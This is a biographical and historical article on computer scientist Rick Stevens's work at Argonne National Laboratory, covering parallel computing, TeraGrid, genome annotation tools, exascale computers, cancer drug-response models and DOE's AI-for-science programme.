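# Rick Stevens: career at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago

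## From programmer to head of a computing division, 1982 to 2004

Rick Stevens is a computer scientist who has worked since 1982 at Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory near Chicago. He is Argonne's associate laboratory director for Computing, Environment and Life Sciences (CELS) and a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. *Rick L Stevens*, his official Argonne biography, also lists him as an Argonne Distinguished Fellow and as leader of projects on infectious disease, cancer and low-dose radiation. He directs ModCon, the consortium that develops AI models for the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. Long before he took on these roles, he worked on parallel computing, which splits one calculation across many processors that work at the same time.

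The Department of Energy (DOE) funds 17 national laboratories, which run computers and instruments that a single university could rarely afford. Argonne was the first of them. DOE pays UChicago Argonne, LLC, a company of the University of Chicago, to manage it. In 2001 the university still operated the laboratory in its own name. Many senior staff, including Stevens, hold posts at both institutions, which founded a joint Computation Institute in 1999.

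Stevens became an associate laboratory director in April 2006. The post ranks between the head of the laboratory and the heads of its research divisions, and its holder is responsible for a group of divisions called a directorate. Argonne National Laboratory's *Stevens Named Argonne Associate Laboratory Director for Computing and Life Sciences* (2006) lists the four parts of his directorate: biosciences, mathematics and computer science, the Computation Institute, and a new institute for genomics. Robert Rosner, Argonne's director at the time, praised Stevens's "strategic vision" and his understanding of how DOE works.

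### Education and arrival at Argonne

Stevens started programming at 14, on an IBM computer. He studied physics and computer science at Michigan State University from 1978 to 1980 and worked there as a programmer for the College of Natural Science. He then moved to Western Michigan University, where he earned a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics and philosophy in 1984.

Stevens was still an undergraduate when he came to Argonne in 1982. He was a resident associate there in 1982–83 and again in 1983–84, worked as a systems programmer at Western Michigan, and was president of a software company, Auriga, until 1985. After graduating, he took graduate courses for a year at the University of Illinois at Urbana–Champaign, and from 1986 to 1990 he was in a doctoral programme at Northwestern University. His Argonne and University of Chicago biographies list no degrees, so they do not show whether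 he completed the doctorate.

In 1985 he became manager of Argonne's Advanced Computing Research Facility (ACRF), and he kept that job until 1991.

### What parallel machines could and could not do

Suppose a computer has to add a million numbers. One processor needs 999,999 additions, one after another. Ten processors can each add 100,000 of the numbers at the same time, and one processor then adds the ten subtotals. This takes about as long as 100,000 additions, a tenth of the original time.

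Communication between processors limits the speedup. Suppose that sending one subtotal takes as long as 1,000 additions, and that the collecting processor can receive only one at a time. Ten processors then finish the job in the time of about 109,000 additions, still roughly nine times faster than a single processor. With 1,000 processors, each does its own share in 999 steps, but collecting the other 999 subtotals takes as long as about a million additions, so the job finishes no sooner than it would on one processor.

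Argonne's researchers had a version of this problem with real programs. *Activities and Operations of the Advanced Computing Research Facility* (Pieper, 1989) reported run times for OTTER, a program that proves mathematical theorems. Stevens's colleagues Anita Jindal, William McCune and Ross Overbeek had split it across the processors of one ACRF machine, the Encore Multimax. The table gives the run times for two test problems and the speedups over one processor, calculated from those times.

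| Processors | SAM's lemma (seconds) | Speedup | Łukasiewicz problem (hours:minutes) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.92 | 1.0 | 21:35 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 21.07 | 2.0 | 9:51 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 10.98 | 3.9 | 5:15 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 6.38 | 6.7 | 3:50 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 6.33 | 6.8 | 3:20 | 6.5 |

With up to four processors, the speedup is about as large as it could be. A search can speed up by slightly more than the number of processors, probably because several processes try things in a different order and may find the proof sooner. Going from eight to ten processors speeds up the proof of SAM's lemma by almost nothing. The group blamed heavy traffic at the master process, through which all the work had to pass, and began designing a version without that bottleneck.

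### The Advanced Computing Research Facility

Argonne opened the ACRF in 1983 or 1984 (its own accounts differ) to let researchers try new parallel computer designs. Its first machine was a Denelcor HEP, then the only commercial computer whose processors could each follow separate instructions on separate data. Manufacturers were trying many designs, and the laboratory bought a range of machines. During 1985 and early 1986 it installed four new machines within five months, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Activities and operations of the Advanced Computing Research Facility*. The collection eventually grew to nine.

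These computers had little in common, which made it hard to write software for them. On the Encore, 20 processors read and wrote a single shared memory, so a program had to keep two of them from changing the same number at once. Intel's hypercube had 32 nodes, each with its own half megabyte of memory, so a program had to pass data between nodes as messages. The Connection Machine had 16,384 very simple processors that all carried out the same instruction at the same time. Even adding a million numbers required a different program on each of the three. A scientist who worked for a year to adapt a climate model to one machine could lose most of that work when the laboratory replaced it.

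Argonne addressed this by putting a layer of software between the program and the machine. The scientist writes a general command, such as an order to send a block of data to another process, and the layer carries it out in the way the particular computer requires. When moving to a new computer, programmers rewrite the layer once and can leave the scientific programs largely unchanged. In *Computing Facilities @ Argonne*, Stevens (2001) named two such systems from the laboratory, Monmacs and p4, as precursors of MPI, the standard that most large scientific programs now use to pass messages. Such a layer can slow programs down, and the division's history, Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Computing Research Facility*, lists portability "without a sacrifice in performance" as one of the facility's research aims.

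Stevens's main job was to keep a room full of experimental computers usable by outsiders. In a typical year the staff approved more than a hundred projects. He did not lead the research. In Pieper's staff list for 1988, Jack Dongarra is the ACRF's scientific director and Ewing Lusk the deputy, while Stevens is manager of computing facilities for the whole Mathematics and Computer Science Division. He did contribute to the portability work as one of the eight co-authors of *Portable Programs for Parallel Processors*, a 1987 book by Argonne researchers and their collaborators.

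Teaching was also a large part of the facility's work. Argonne ran ten classes on parallel computing in the period that Pieper covered, with 20 to 25 people in each, and Stevens taught a two-week course at the Australian National University in December 1988. He later said that more than 1,000 computer scientists had trained at the ACRF.

Stevens became associate director of the division in 1991 and later its director. Argonne confirmed the directorship in its 2006 notice but gave no dates for it.

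In 1992, at DOE's request, Argonne shifted the facility from experimental machines to ones that could do steady scientific work, and in 1993 it installed a 128-node IBM SP, the only one of that size at the time. In 1999 the division built Chiba City, a cluster of 256 PC-type computing nodes running Linux, to test whether software still worked at large scale. The software often failed. Stevens told an audience in May 2001 that the usual command for starting jobs on other computers stopped working at 256 of them, and that the network equipment malfunctioned when 32 nodes tried to start up through it at once. He called scalability "an unrecognized crisis" and predicted that everyone would need better solutions within three to five years.

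### The Futures Laboratory

Faster computers produced more data than a scientist could take in on a desktop screen, and the people who needed to look at it together often worked in different cities. Stevens's archived personal page, *Rick Stevens*, describes the Futures Laboratory, a research group he started in 1994 to work on both problems. He led this research himself, and it is the clearest example of work he initiated in these years.

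For visualization, the group built the ActiveMural, a wall display that joined 15 projected panels into one picture of 4,096 by 1,995 pixels, about six times as many pixels as the screen of the graphics supercomputer that the ACRF had bought in 1988. Argonne also had a CAVE, a small room with images projected on its walls so that a person inside seems to stand within the data. The Electronic Visualization Laboratory at the University of Illinois at Chicago had invented the CAVE. By Stevens's account, Argonne added the first interactive CAVE application with a supercomputer "in the loop" in 1994. The IBM SP computed while the researcher watched, so the researcher could change a simulation and see the result without waiting for the run to finish.

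The group's best-known product was the Access Grid, a system for meetings between whole rooms of people. Each site had several cameras and microphones and a large display that showed all the other sites at once, along with shared slides or data. Videoconferencing in the 1990s mostly linked one person or camera to another. Argonne had five Access Grid rooms by 2001. In the following years, Stevens's projects included a trial of this kind of technology for surgery and emergency medicine. Access Grid 3.0 won an R&D 100 award in 2007.

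### The National Computational Science Alliance

Stevens was also chief architect of the National Computational Science Alliance from 1997 to 2001, according to Argonne and UChicago Argonne LLC's *Rick L. Stevens*. His archived personal page gives 2000 to 2005, which is hard to reconcile with those dates.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university science, had paid for separate supercomputer centres for about ten years. In March 1997 it chose two large partnerships to replace that programme (NSF, *NSF Announces New Computer Partnerships*, 1997). One was the Alliance, which was led by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois and included more than 50 institutions.

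They wanted to build a "grid", by analogy with the electricity supply, that would let a researcher use computing power, stored data and instruments without having to care where they were. Ian Foster, a colleague of Stevens at Argonne, explained the need for it in *The Grid* (2002). He wrote that a personal computer of 2001 was as fast as a supercomputer of 1990, but that scientists' demands had grown even faster.

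Stevens was first author of an article on the plan, *From the I-WAY to the National Technology Grid* (1997), with Paul Woodward, Tom DeFanti and Charlie Catlett. The I-WAY was a 1995 experiment that joined supercomputers over fast networks for a conference. A chief architect in such a partnership decides how the pieces should fit together, and other groups build most of them. Foster's laboratory at Argonne and Chicago worked with partners at the University of Southern California to develop the Globus Toolkit, software that let a user log in once and run jobs at several sites. DeFanti's Electronic Visualization Laboratory worked on tools that let people in different places explore the same data in virtual reality, according to the laboratory's *NCSA*. NSF supplied the network and in May 1997 gave 35 more research institutions grants to connect to its high-speed backbone.

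The Alliance produced a prototype. Using several centres routinely as one system required faster links and similar computers at each end, and the next project was meant to provide both.

### TeraGrid

In August 2001 NSF awarded $53 million over three years to four institutions for a "distributed terascale facility", soon known as TeraGrid. (The headline of the San Diego Supercomputer Center's announcement, *NSF Pledges $35 Million for a Distributed Terascale Facility* (2001), transposes the digits; its text and Physics Today's *NSF TeraGrid* (2001) both give $53 million.) The plan called for a total of 13.6 teraflops, or 13.6 trillion calculations a second.

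| Site | Planned computing power (teraflops) | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| NCSA, Illinois | 8 | Large computations |
| San Diego Supercomputer Center | just over 4 | Storing and managing data |
| Argonne | 1 | Grid software, visualization and networks |
| California Institute of Technology | 0.4 | Online access to large scientific data collections |

A dedicated optical network was to join the sites at 40 gigabits a second, 16 times the speed of the fastest research networks of the time. At full speed, it would send a terabyte of data from Illinois to California in a little over three minutes. The same transfer would have taken almost an hour on the older networks, even with no other traffic.

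Before TeraGrid, it usually made sense for scientists to compute where the data already was, or to make do with less data. With TeraGrid, a researcher could keep a data collection in San Diego, run the calculation in Illinois and send the result to Argonne to be turned into images. Dan Reed, the director of NCSA, said in Rogala's interview *NCSA's Dan Reed Talks About the TeraGrid* (2001) that weather models could work at a scale of one kilometre, and that physicists looking for gravitational waves could feed measurements from their detectors straight into large-scale analysis. Because all four sites were to run similar Linux clusters, a group could also develop a program on its own PCs and move it to the large machines without much rewriting.

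These were promises, and Reed had reason to make them sound good, but the project was built. By August 2005, researchers around the country could use TeraGrid, and that month NSF committed a further $150 million over five years to run and improve it.

Argonne lists Stevens as TeraGrid's director from 2000 to 2004. The award came after 2000, so that year presumably covers work on the proposal, which he was already describing in his May 2001 talk. He shared the leadership with Fran Berman, Foster, Paul Messina and Reed, who named the five of them as the principals who would set policy together and gave his own title as TeraGrid's chief architect. IBM, Intel and the telephone company Qwest supplied most of the hardware and the network. Stevens's main contribution seems to have been getting four institutions, each with its own machines and ways of working, to build one system.

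### Honours, and a turn towards biology

The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected Stevens a fellow in 2003. insideHPC's *Argonne's Rick Stevens Named ACM Fellow* (January 2021) reported that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, had also named him a fellow, in a class of 95. The ACM cited his work on collaborative environments, high-performance computing and tools for large scientific projects. The University of Chicago also lists a World Technology Award (2004), a DOE Secretary's achievement award (2022), a Gordon Bell special prize (2022) and a place among the trade publication HPCwire's "35 Legends" (2024). The Gordon Bell prize went to a team for research on COVID-19.

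In a talk in May 2001, Stevens predicted computers with far more than a million processors by 2010. This was too early, since Mira, newly installed at Argonne National Laboratory in 2013, had 786,432. He was closer on exascale computers, which he expected in ten to twenty years. He also said that Argonne's computing should grow in biology and nanoscience, but saw little room for strategic growth in climate research and nuclear engineering, which the laboratory would continue to support. He already had a list of biology projects, ranging from working out what genes do to building computer models of whole cells.

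## Genome software, cancer models and exascale computers, 2004 to 2019

The directorate that Stevens took over in 2006 already had biologists and computer scientists under one leader. Environmental research was later added to its name. The minutes of DOE's advisory committee on scientific computing, ASCAC (2010), list him under his current title in August 2010.

His move into biology makes sense given the state of the field. Overbeek, Olson and colleagues (2013) recalled in *The SEED and the Rapid Annotation of microbial genomes using Subsystems Technology* that in the 1990s a researcher could need several months to identify the genes in a million letters of DNA. Most bacteria have several million. Sequencing then became far cheaper, and interpretation became the bottleneck. Much of that work is comparing long strings of letters with large databases, which is easy to divide among many processors.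 Stevens also had a colleague who had made the same move, Ross Overbeek, who had worked on the parallel version of the theorem prover OTTER. Overbeek became the leading figure in the genome software that Stevens helped to build.

### RAST: from raw sequence to named genes

Sequencing and assembling a bacterial genome produces long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, often in many pieces. Genome annotation means finding the genes in those strings and stating what each probably does. RAST, a free web service that opened in test form in February 2007, annotates genomes automatically.

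RAST relies on earlier work by human experts. An expert takes one process in the cell, called a subsystem, and lists the jobs that proteins do in it. *The RAST Server* (Aziz, Bartels and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of the use of a compound called tricarballylate, a process with four jobs. The expert then fills in a spreadsheet with a row for each organism and a column for each job. Proteins in the same column form a family if they resemble each other over more than 70% of their length. By 2008 the collection had over 600 subsystems, covering more than 500,000 genes.

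RAST then handles a new genome as follows:

1. It finds the genes for transfer and ribosomal RNA, molecules that every cell needs to make proteins. These are easy to recognise, and RAST discards any supposed protein gene that overlaps one of them significantly.
2. A program called GLIMMER2 marks the stretches that look like protein genes. False alarms do little harm at this stage, as long as most of the real genes are among the candidates.
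3. RAST searches the candidates for a few proteins that nearly all bacteria have. It normally finds 8 to 15 of them and uses them to pick out about ten close relatives among the genomes it already knows.
4. It looks for the protein families that those relatives have. Each match gives a gene a name and a corrected starting point.
5. RAST uses the confirmed genes as training examples and searches for protein genes again.
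6. It compares the remaining candidates with the whole collection of about 100,000 families. Only the leftovers go to a much larger general protein database, because that search takes the most computing time.
7. It matches the named genes to subsystems, to estimate which processes the organism can carry out.

The whole job took 12 to 24 hours. To check the results, Aziz and colleagues ran RAST on five genomes that their own curators had already annotated. The two versions gave identical names to between 81.7% and 94.9% of the genes they had in common. Some mismatches were only differences in wording. When the team checked three of the genomes by hand, they found real disagreements for about 4% to 9% of the genes.

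This was a fairly easy test, since RAST's protein families came from the same curated collection. The team acknowledged this and noted that biology had no agreed standard to test against. RAST was also much less informative about unusual organisms. It connected 76% of the genes of one *E. coli* strain to a subsystem, but only 22% of those of *Methanocaldococcus jannaschii*, a microbe only distantly related to the well-studied bacteria.

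Stevens was one of 26 authors, and the paper credits him, Overbeek and Folker Meyer with the system's architecture. The group also built MG-RAST, a version for samples of soil or seawater, in which the DNA of many species is mixed in thousands of short fragments.

### ModelSEED: from genes to growth

Biologists build metabolic models to learn what a list of genes does not show, such as whether a bacterium can live on a particular sugar or would die if a drug blocked a particular enzyme. A model contains all the chemical reactions that the organism's enzymes make possible. Building one used to take about a year. Around 2010 there were some 1,000 complete genomes of bacteria and similar microbes but only about 30 published models, according to *Model SEED Tutorial Part 1*, which Stevens co-wrote with Henry, Devoid and colleagues. He also worked on ModelSEED, the software the tutorial explains,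 which builds models from genomes that RAST has annotated.

An imaginary cell with four reactions illustrates the method. The cell takes in a nutrient, A (reaction 1), and can turn A into B (reaction 2). It grows by combining one unit of A with one of B (reaction 3). It can also excrete A as waste (reaction 4). The matrix S lists how many units of each substance each reaction makes (positive) or uses up (negative).

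| | 1: uptake | 2: A → B | 3: growth | 4: waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The unknowns are the speeds of the reactions, v₁ to v₄, called flows. The method assumes that A and B do not pile up inside the cell, so the cell must use each of them as fast as it makes it. This is the meaning of Sv = 0, which here stands for two equations:

- for A: v₁ − v₂ − v₃ − v₄ = 0
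- for B: v₂ − v₃ = 0

Many sets of flows satisfy both equations, including one in which the cell excretes everything it takes in and never grows. The method therefore selects the set with the fastest growth, on the assumption that evolution has favoured cells that grow fast. Suppose the cell can take in at most 10 units an hour. The second equation gives v₂ = v₃, and the first then becomes v₁ = 2v₃ + v₄. Growth is fastest when the cell takes in all it can and wastes nothing, so v₁ = 10, v₄ = 0 and v₃ = 5.

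The model can now make predictions that a laboratory can test. If a mutation removes the enzyme for reaction 2, v₂ is zero, so v₃ is zero too and the cell cannot grow, which means the gene for that enzyme is essential. The gene for the enzyme in reaction 4 is not essential, because growth stays at 5 without that reaction.

The same calculation exposes gaps in the annotation. If RAST had missed the gene for reaction 2, the model would not grow, although the real bacterium does. In such cases, ModelSEED searches a database of about 12,000 reactions for a small set to add so that the model can grow. It added an average of 56 reactions per model, and the finished models averaged 965 reactions and 688 genes.

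*High-throughput generation, optimization and analysis of genome-scale metabolic models* (2010), the original ModelSEED paper, reports 130 models, each built in about 48 hours. Henry and colleagues compared 22 of them with experiments on which genes are essential and which nutrients a bacterium can use. The models were right 66% of the time at first and 87% after optimization, in which the team added and removed reactions until the models agreed better with the experiments. The 66% figure is the better guide to how ModelSEED would do on a new organism, because the optimized models were scored on the same experiments used to adjust them.

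ModelSEED did less well in a later comparison, published in *gapseq* (2021) by the developers of a rival tool of the same name. They checked both tools against 10,538 laboratory results on whether a microbe has a particular enzyme activity. ModelSEED's models correctly included the enzyme in 30% of all cases and wrongly lacked it in 28%, so they missed almost half of the activities that were present. The gapseq models wrongly lacked the enzyme in 6% of cases. Developers tend to choose tests that suit their own software, but the gap is large. ModelSEED did become much faster. Its second version could build a model, including annotation, in under ten minutes, according to *A systematic assessment of current genome-scale metabolic reconstruction tools* (2019).

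### What the genome tools became

In early 2008, RAST had 120 users outside the team, who had annotated 350 genomes. By late 2013, Overbeek and colleagues counted more than 12,000 users and 60,000 genomes.

RAST also supplied the annotations for PATRIC, a database of disease-causing bacteria that Stevens led with money from the National Institutes of Health. At the same time, he was one of the leaders of KBase, DOE's own computing system for biologists, according to the Krell Institute's *Rick Stevens, Argonne National Laboratory and University of Chicago*. PATRIC later merged with two virus databases to form the Bacterial and Viral Bioinformatics Resource Center (BV-BRC), as *Introducing the Bacterial and Viral Bioinformatics Resource Center (BV-BRC)* (2023) describes. Stevens leads the combined centre. Shukla, Wattam and colleagues (2026) reported in *BV-BRC* that it holds over 14 million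 genomes and offers 33 analysis services, along with an AI assistant that answers questions in ordinary language and guides users through an analysis.

### Planning the exascale computer

Meanwhile, Stevens was helping to plan exascale computers, which can do at least 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, a thousand times as many as the best computers of the time. In April, May and June 2007, three DOE laboratories held public "town hall" meetings on what scientists would do with such a machine. Stevens chaired the process with Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley and Thomas Zacharia of Oak Ridge, and about 450 researchers took part.

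*Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment* (Simon, Zacharia and Stevens, 2007) described uses for exascale computers in many fields. Climate models could show local effects in more detail, and engineers could run many versions of a reactor design to find one that was both safer and cheaper. The three chairs expected exascale machines around 2022 if the industry continued as usual, and perhaps in 2017 if the government invested early. They estimated that each machine would cost $100 million to $200 million, but noted that nobody had done a detailed study. They also warned that hundreds of thousands of programmers in industry did not yet know how to write software for chips with a thousand processors.

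Stevens continued in this planning role. In December 2009 he chaired a workshop on hardware for exascale computing in the Department of Energy's *Scientific Grand Challenges Workshop Series*. He and Andy White of Los Alamos then co-chaired a group from eight laboratories that drew up a plan for DOE, with the first machines due in 2018. He was still one of the group's leaders in 2016. Stevens did not direct DOE's Exascale Computing Project, which started that year to develop the software and technology. Its first director was Paul Messina, also of Argonne.

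Electric power was the hardest limit. In their 2010 slides, Stevens and White, in *A DOE Laboratory plan for providing exascale applications and technologies*, took as their starting point a machine of 2009 with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and a power draw of 6 megawatts. Dividing the power by the speed gives the energy for one operation:

6,000,000 watts ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) = 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules, or 3,000 picojoules.

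An exascale machine built in the same way would have needed 3,000 megawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. The goal was 20 megawatts:

20,000,000 watts ÷ (10¹⁸ operations a second) = 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, or 20 picojoules.

Each operation therefore had to use 150 times less energy, and the 20 picojoules had to cover fetching the numbers from memory as well as the arithmetic. Better cooling and power supplies could save only 10% to 20%. Stevens and White expected most of the improvement to come from processors, which might become 10 to 20 times more efficient, largely by moving data less.

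A second difficulty was that the successor to the 2009 machine would have to run about a billion operations at once, up from about 225,000. With so many more parts, failures would be more frequent, and the existing methods for restarting a calculation would take up more and more of the machine's time.

### Aurora

Argonne's own exascale computer, Aurora, was first planned as a 180-petaflop (0.18-exaflop) machine. In April 2015 DOE announced a $200 million contract for it with Intel, with the supercomputer maker Cray as subcontractor and delivery due in 2018. It was to use a future Intel processor code-named Knights Hill. Intel dropped that processor in 2017 and said a design made specifically for exascale would replace it. DOE and Argonne changed the order to match, and in March 2019 they announced a new contract, worth more than $500 million, for an exascale Aurora in 2021.

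Aurora also missed its second delivery date. In July 2020 Intel disclosed that a defect in its new 7-nanometre manufacturing process had put production about a year behind its internal target. Aurora's graphics processors, which do most of its arithmetic, depended on that process, and Intel turned to outside manufacturers for some of their parts. Meanwhile Argonne installed a smaller computer, Polaris, so that scientists could prepare their programs. Workers fitted the last of Aurora's 10,624 blades, each with six graphics processors, in June 2023. Aurora reached 0.585 exaflops that November with about half of the machine running, and passed one exaflop in May 2024. Argonne opened it to researchers in January 2025, almost seven years after the first delivery date and about four years after the second.

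Frontier at Oak Ridge, which uses processors from Intel's competitor AMD, had passed an exaflop first, in May 2022. The table compares the two machines with the 2010 plan, using their speeds on the standard test for ranking supercomputers.

| Machine | Speed (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2009 | 0.002 (peak) | 6 | 3,000 |
| Goal for 2018 | 1 (peak) | 20 | 20 |
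| Frontier, May 2022 | 1.102 (measured) | 21.1 | 19 |
| Aurora, May 2024 | 1.012 (measured) | 38.7 | 38 |

In the test, Aurora reached only about half of its theoretical peak of about 1.98 exaflops, with 87% of its nodes in use. Dividing its power by the theoretical peak instead of the test result gives a better figure, just under 20 picojoules per operation.

The main criticism of the project is that it twice depended on an Intel chip that did not yet exist, and both times Intel failed to deliver the chip as planned. Intel's explanation accounts for the second delay, but it does not settle whether the project should have relied so heavily on one supplier's plans. On the other hand, without the first failure Argonne would have received a machine with less than a fifth of Aurora's measured speed. The 2007 forecast by Simon, Zacharia and Stevens was right about 2022, the date they gave if nothing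 special happened to speed up development, but its price estimate was much too low.

### Cancer and deep learning

Stevens moved into deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, through one of the programs DOE wanted to run on exascale machines. In 2016 DOE and the National Cancer Institute began a joint programme on three problems: how the protein RAS drives tumours, how tumour cells respond to drugs, and what can be learned from the records of millions of patients. Stevens led CANDLE (the Cancer Distributed Learning Environment), the shared software for all three. It let researchers train many versions of a neural network at once on a supercomputer and keep the best. CANDLE won an R&D 100 award in 2023.

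Argonne concentrated on drug response. The data come from laboratories that grow tumour cells in dishes, add a drug at several doses and measure how many cells survive. A model takes a description of the cells, usually how active each gene is, and the drug's chemical structure, and predicts how strongly the drug will inhibit the cells' growth. If the predictions were accurate enough, a computer could screen thousands of drugs and suggest a few to test on a given type of tumour.

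By 2022 researchers had published more than 60 papers with deep-learning models for this task, many reporting high accuracy. Because the researchers had used different data and tests, it was hard to tell which model was best, or whether any would work outside the laboratory that supplied its data. Stevens also leads CANDLE's successor, IMPROVE, which set out to compare the models fairly.

Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*, trained six models on each of five public datasets and tested them on all five. The datasets held 587,709 measurements in total. Five of the models used deep learning, including UNO, which came from the Argonne group. The sixth, LGBM, used an older method based on decision trees. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing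 the average, and negative for a model that does worse.

The models did well when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data. UNO averaged 0.785 and LGBM 0.765, so deep learning added very little accuracy. All the models did much worse on datasets not used in training, and many scores were negative. One of the better results was UNO's 0.631 on one dataset after training on the largest. The journal version of *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (2026) includes a more typical case, in which models were trained on a dataset called GDSCv1 and tested on the other four. LGBM averaged 0.34 and GraphDRP, a deep-learning model, averaged 0.23.

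Part of the drop comes from differences between the experiments. The laboratories behind GDSCv1 counted surviving cells with a different chemical test from most of the others, so even a perfect model of one dataset would make errors on another. The high scores were also inflated because Partin and colleagues had divided each dataset at random, so the same drugs and cells appeared in both training and test data. Some drugs kill almost all cells and others almost none, so a model can score well by learning each drug's average effect without learning anything about why it works. Szalai and colleagues made this objection to the field in general, according to *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* (2026).

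*Large-scale AI-Ready Data for Anti-Cancer Drug Response Modeling* (Lavelle, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Stevens as last author, tested the models on drugs absent from their training data. It also enlarged the training data to about 5.5 million experiments with nearly 54,000 drugs to see whether more data would help. The table gives the average R² for two of the models.

| Test | UNO, original data | UNO, enlarged data | GraphDRP, original data | GraphDRP, enlarged data |
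|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known drugs and cells in new pairs | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| New cells | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| New drugs | 0.03 | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| New drugs and new cells | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.26 | 0.08 |

Models trained on the original data had almost no ability to predict responses to a new drug. The enlarged data helped, although the results varied widely depending on which drugs were held back for testing. Scores for drugs already in the training data fell slightly, probably because 78% of the new collection comes from the National Cancer Institute's NCI-60 screen, which measures survival in yet another way. An R² of 0.22 might help a laboratory decide which compounds to try first, but it is much too low for choosing a patient's treatment. Nearly all of these measurements also come from cells in a dish, whose responses are easier to predict than those of tumours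 in people.

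## The case for a national AI programme, 2019 to 2024

Stevens co-chaired the 2007 town halls on exascale computing, and nine years later DOE started the Exascale Computing Project. In 2019 he tried the same approach with AI. In the slides *AI for Science*, Stevens, Taylor and colleagues (2020) called AI "What's Next After Exascale" and noted that they had modelled the 2019 meetings on the 2007 town halls.

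### Seven town halls and two reports

Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley hosted four meetings between July and October 2019, and DOE's laboratories held three more in 2022. Stevens later told the Senate that over 1,300 scientists and engineers had taken part in the seven meetings, from all 17 laboratories, more than 30 universities and dozens of companies. That total may be too low, because the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2020), which advises DOE, counted over 1,300 people at the 2019 meetings alone, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI* gives over 1,000 for 2022. The turnout shows strong interest within the laboratories, but it is weaker evidence that the country needed a large AI programme, since many of those present stood to gain from one.

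Stevens chaired the 2019 meetings with Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Lawrence Berkeley. Their report, *AI for Science* (2020), covers 16 topics, from nuclear physics to computer hardware. Two proposals recur in many of its chapters.

A surrogate model is a neural network that imitates a slow simulation. Making a three-dimensional simulation ten times finer in each direction requires 1,000 times as many points and usually time steps a tenth as long, so the work grows 10,000-fold. To avoid this, researchers run the full simulation for a limited number of cases, train a network on the results and use the network for the remaining cases. One such surrogate, for hot plasma in fusion research, ran over 5,000 times faster than the original program. A network can go wrong on cases unlike those in its training data, and Stevens and his co-chairs listed the limits of such extrapolation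 among the open problems.

The other is the "self-driving" laboratory, in which an AI system chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one. The chapter on materials suggested that machine learning could cut the time needed to discover a new class of battery materials from 14 years to less than five.

The 2020 report was fairly restrained. Its co-chairs wrote that AI "will not magically address" the problems they described, and that they were not offering a detailed plan. In September 2020 a subcommittee of the advisory committee went further, recommending a ten-year programme with as much money as DOE's exascale initiative, which Senator Joe Manchin later put at $1.8 billion. It also concluded that commercial tools were not enough, because scientific data are often sparse and unlabelled, and scientists need models that obey physical laws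 and estimate their own errors.

AI had advanced by the time of the next workshops. The Department of Energy (2023) listed changes between 2019 and 2022 that included the release of language models and AI predictions of the shapes of a billion proteins. In *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023) now argued that small projects in separate laboratories would leave the country behind. Stevens was one of the six authors, each from a different laboratory. They proposed campaigns, each with hundreds of people, on surrogate models, foundation models, the design of new materials, the control of complex machines, robotic laboratories and AI for programming. They also wrote much more about international competition, and described a race "deeper and more consequential" than any in the past 60 years.

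### Foundation models

The drug-response networks that Stevens's group had worked on did one job each. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. They build one roughly as follows:

1. They collect a large and varied body of data, such as scientific papers, computer code, measurements and the output of simulations, and convert it into a form that a neural network can read.
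2. They hide parts of the data and train the network to predict them. Nobody has to label the examples, because the hidden part is the correct answer.
3. They train the network a little further on a small number of examples of the job they want it to do.

This suits DOE, which has a great deal of data but few examples that experts have labelled. In a small-scale example, Luc Peterson's team at Lawrence Livermore trained a network on 30,000 rough simulations of laser fusion, then adjusted it with the results of 19 real experiments. The network predicted later experiments with significantly smaller errors than the simulations alone.

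Carter and colleagues wanted a foundation model for each of several fields that would be the "digital equivalent" of a human expert. Each model would process its field's entire literature along with DOE's own data, find contradictions between published results, and suggest new materials or experiments. The group expected programs that combined AI with conventional simulations at first, and complete replacements for those simulations within several years. DOE later asked the National Academies the more modest question of how foundation models could complement traditional supercomputing (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

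The evidence for digital experts was thin in 2023. Most of the scientific successes in the report came from narrow models. To showcase OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the report includes a paragraph the model wrote on how AI could help DOE, which demonstrates little beyond fluent prose. Carter and colleagues also quoted a warning that when many applications depend on one model, they all inherit its faults.

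Stevens told the Senate that language models had become useful in science "maybe a decade earlier than we thought".

### The argument he took to the Senate

On 7 September 2023 the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, which Manchin chaired, held a hearing on AI and DOE. Stevens testified alongside David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy; Anna Puglisi, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Georgetown University; and Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers for DOE.

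In his written statement, *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), Stevens argued that whichever country led in AI for science would lead in scientific discovery, and that companies would not build everything that science and national security needed. He said DOE had the data, the computers and the people, so it should build its own systems, in a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He thought it "quite possible" that powerful enough AI could bring a century of progress in ten years.

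Stevens described the goal more boldly in his spoken statement. According to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, he suggested that people might call it artificial general intelligence for scientific work, or even "a super-intelligence for science". He does not use those terms in the written text, though he does call for AI techniques that go beyond human reasoning and learning.

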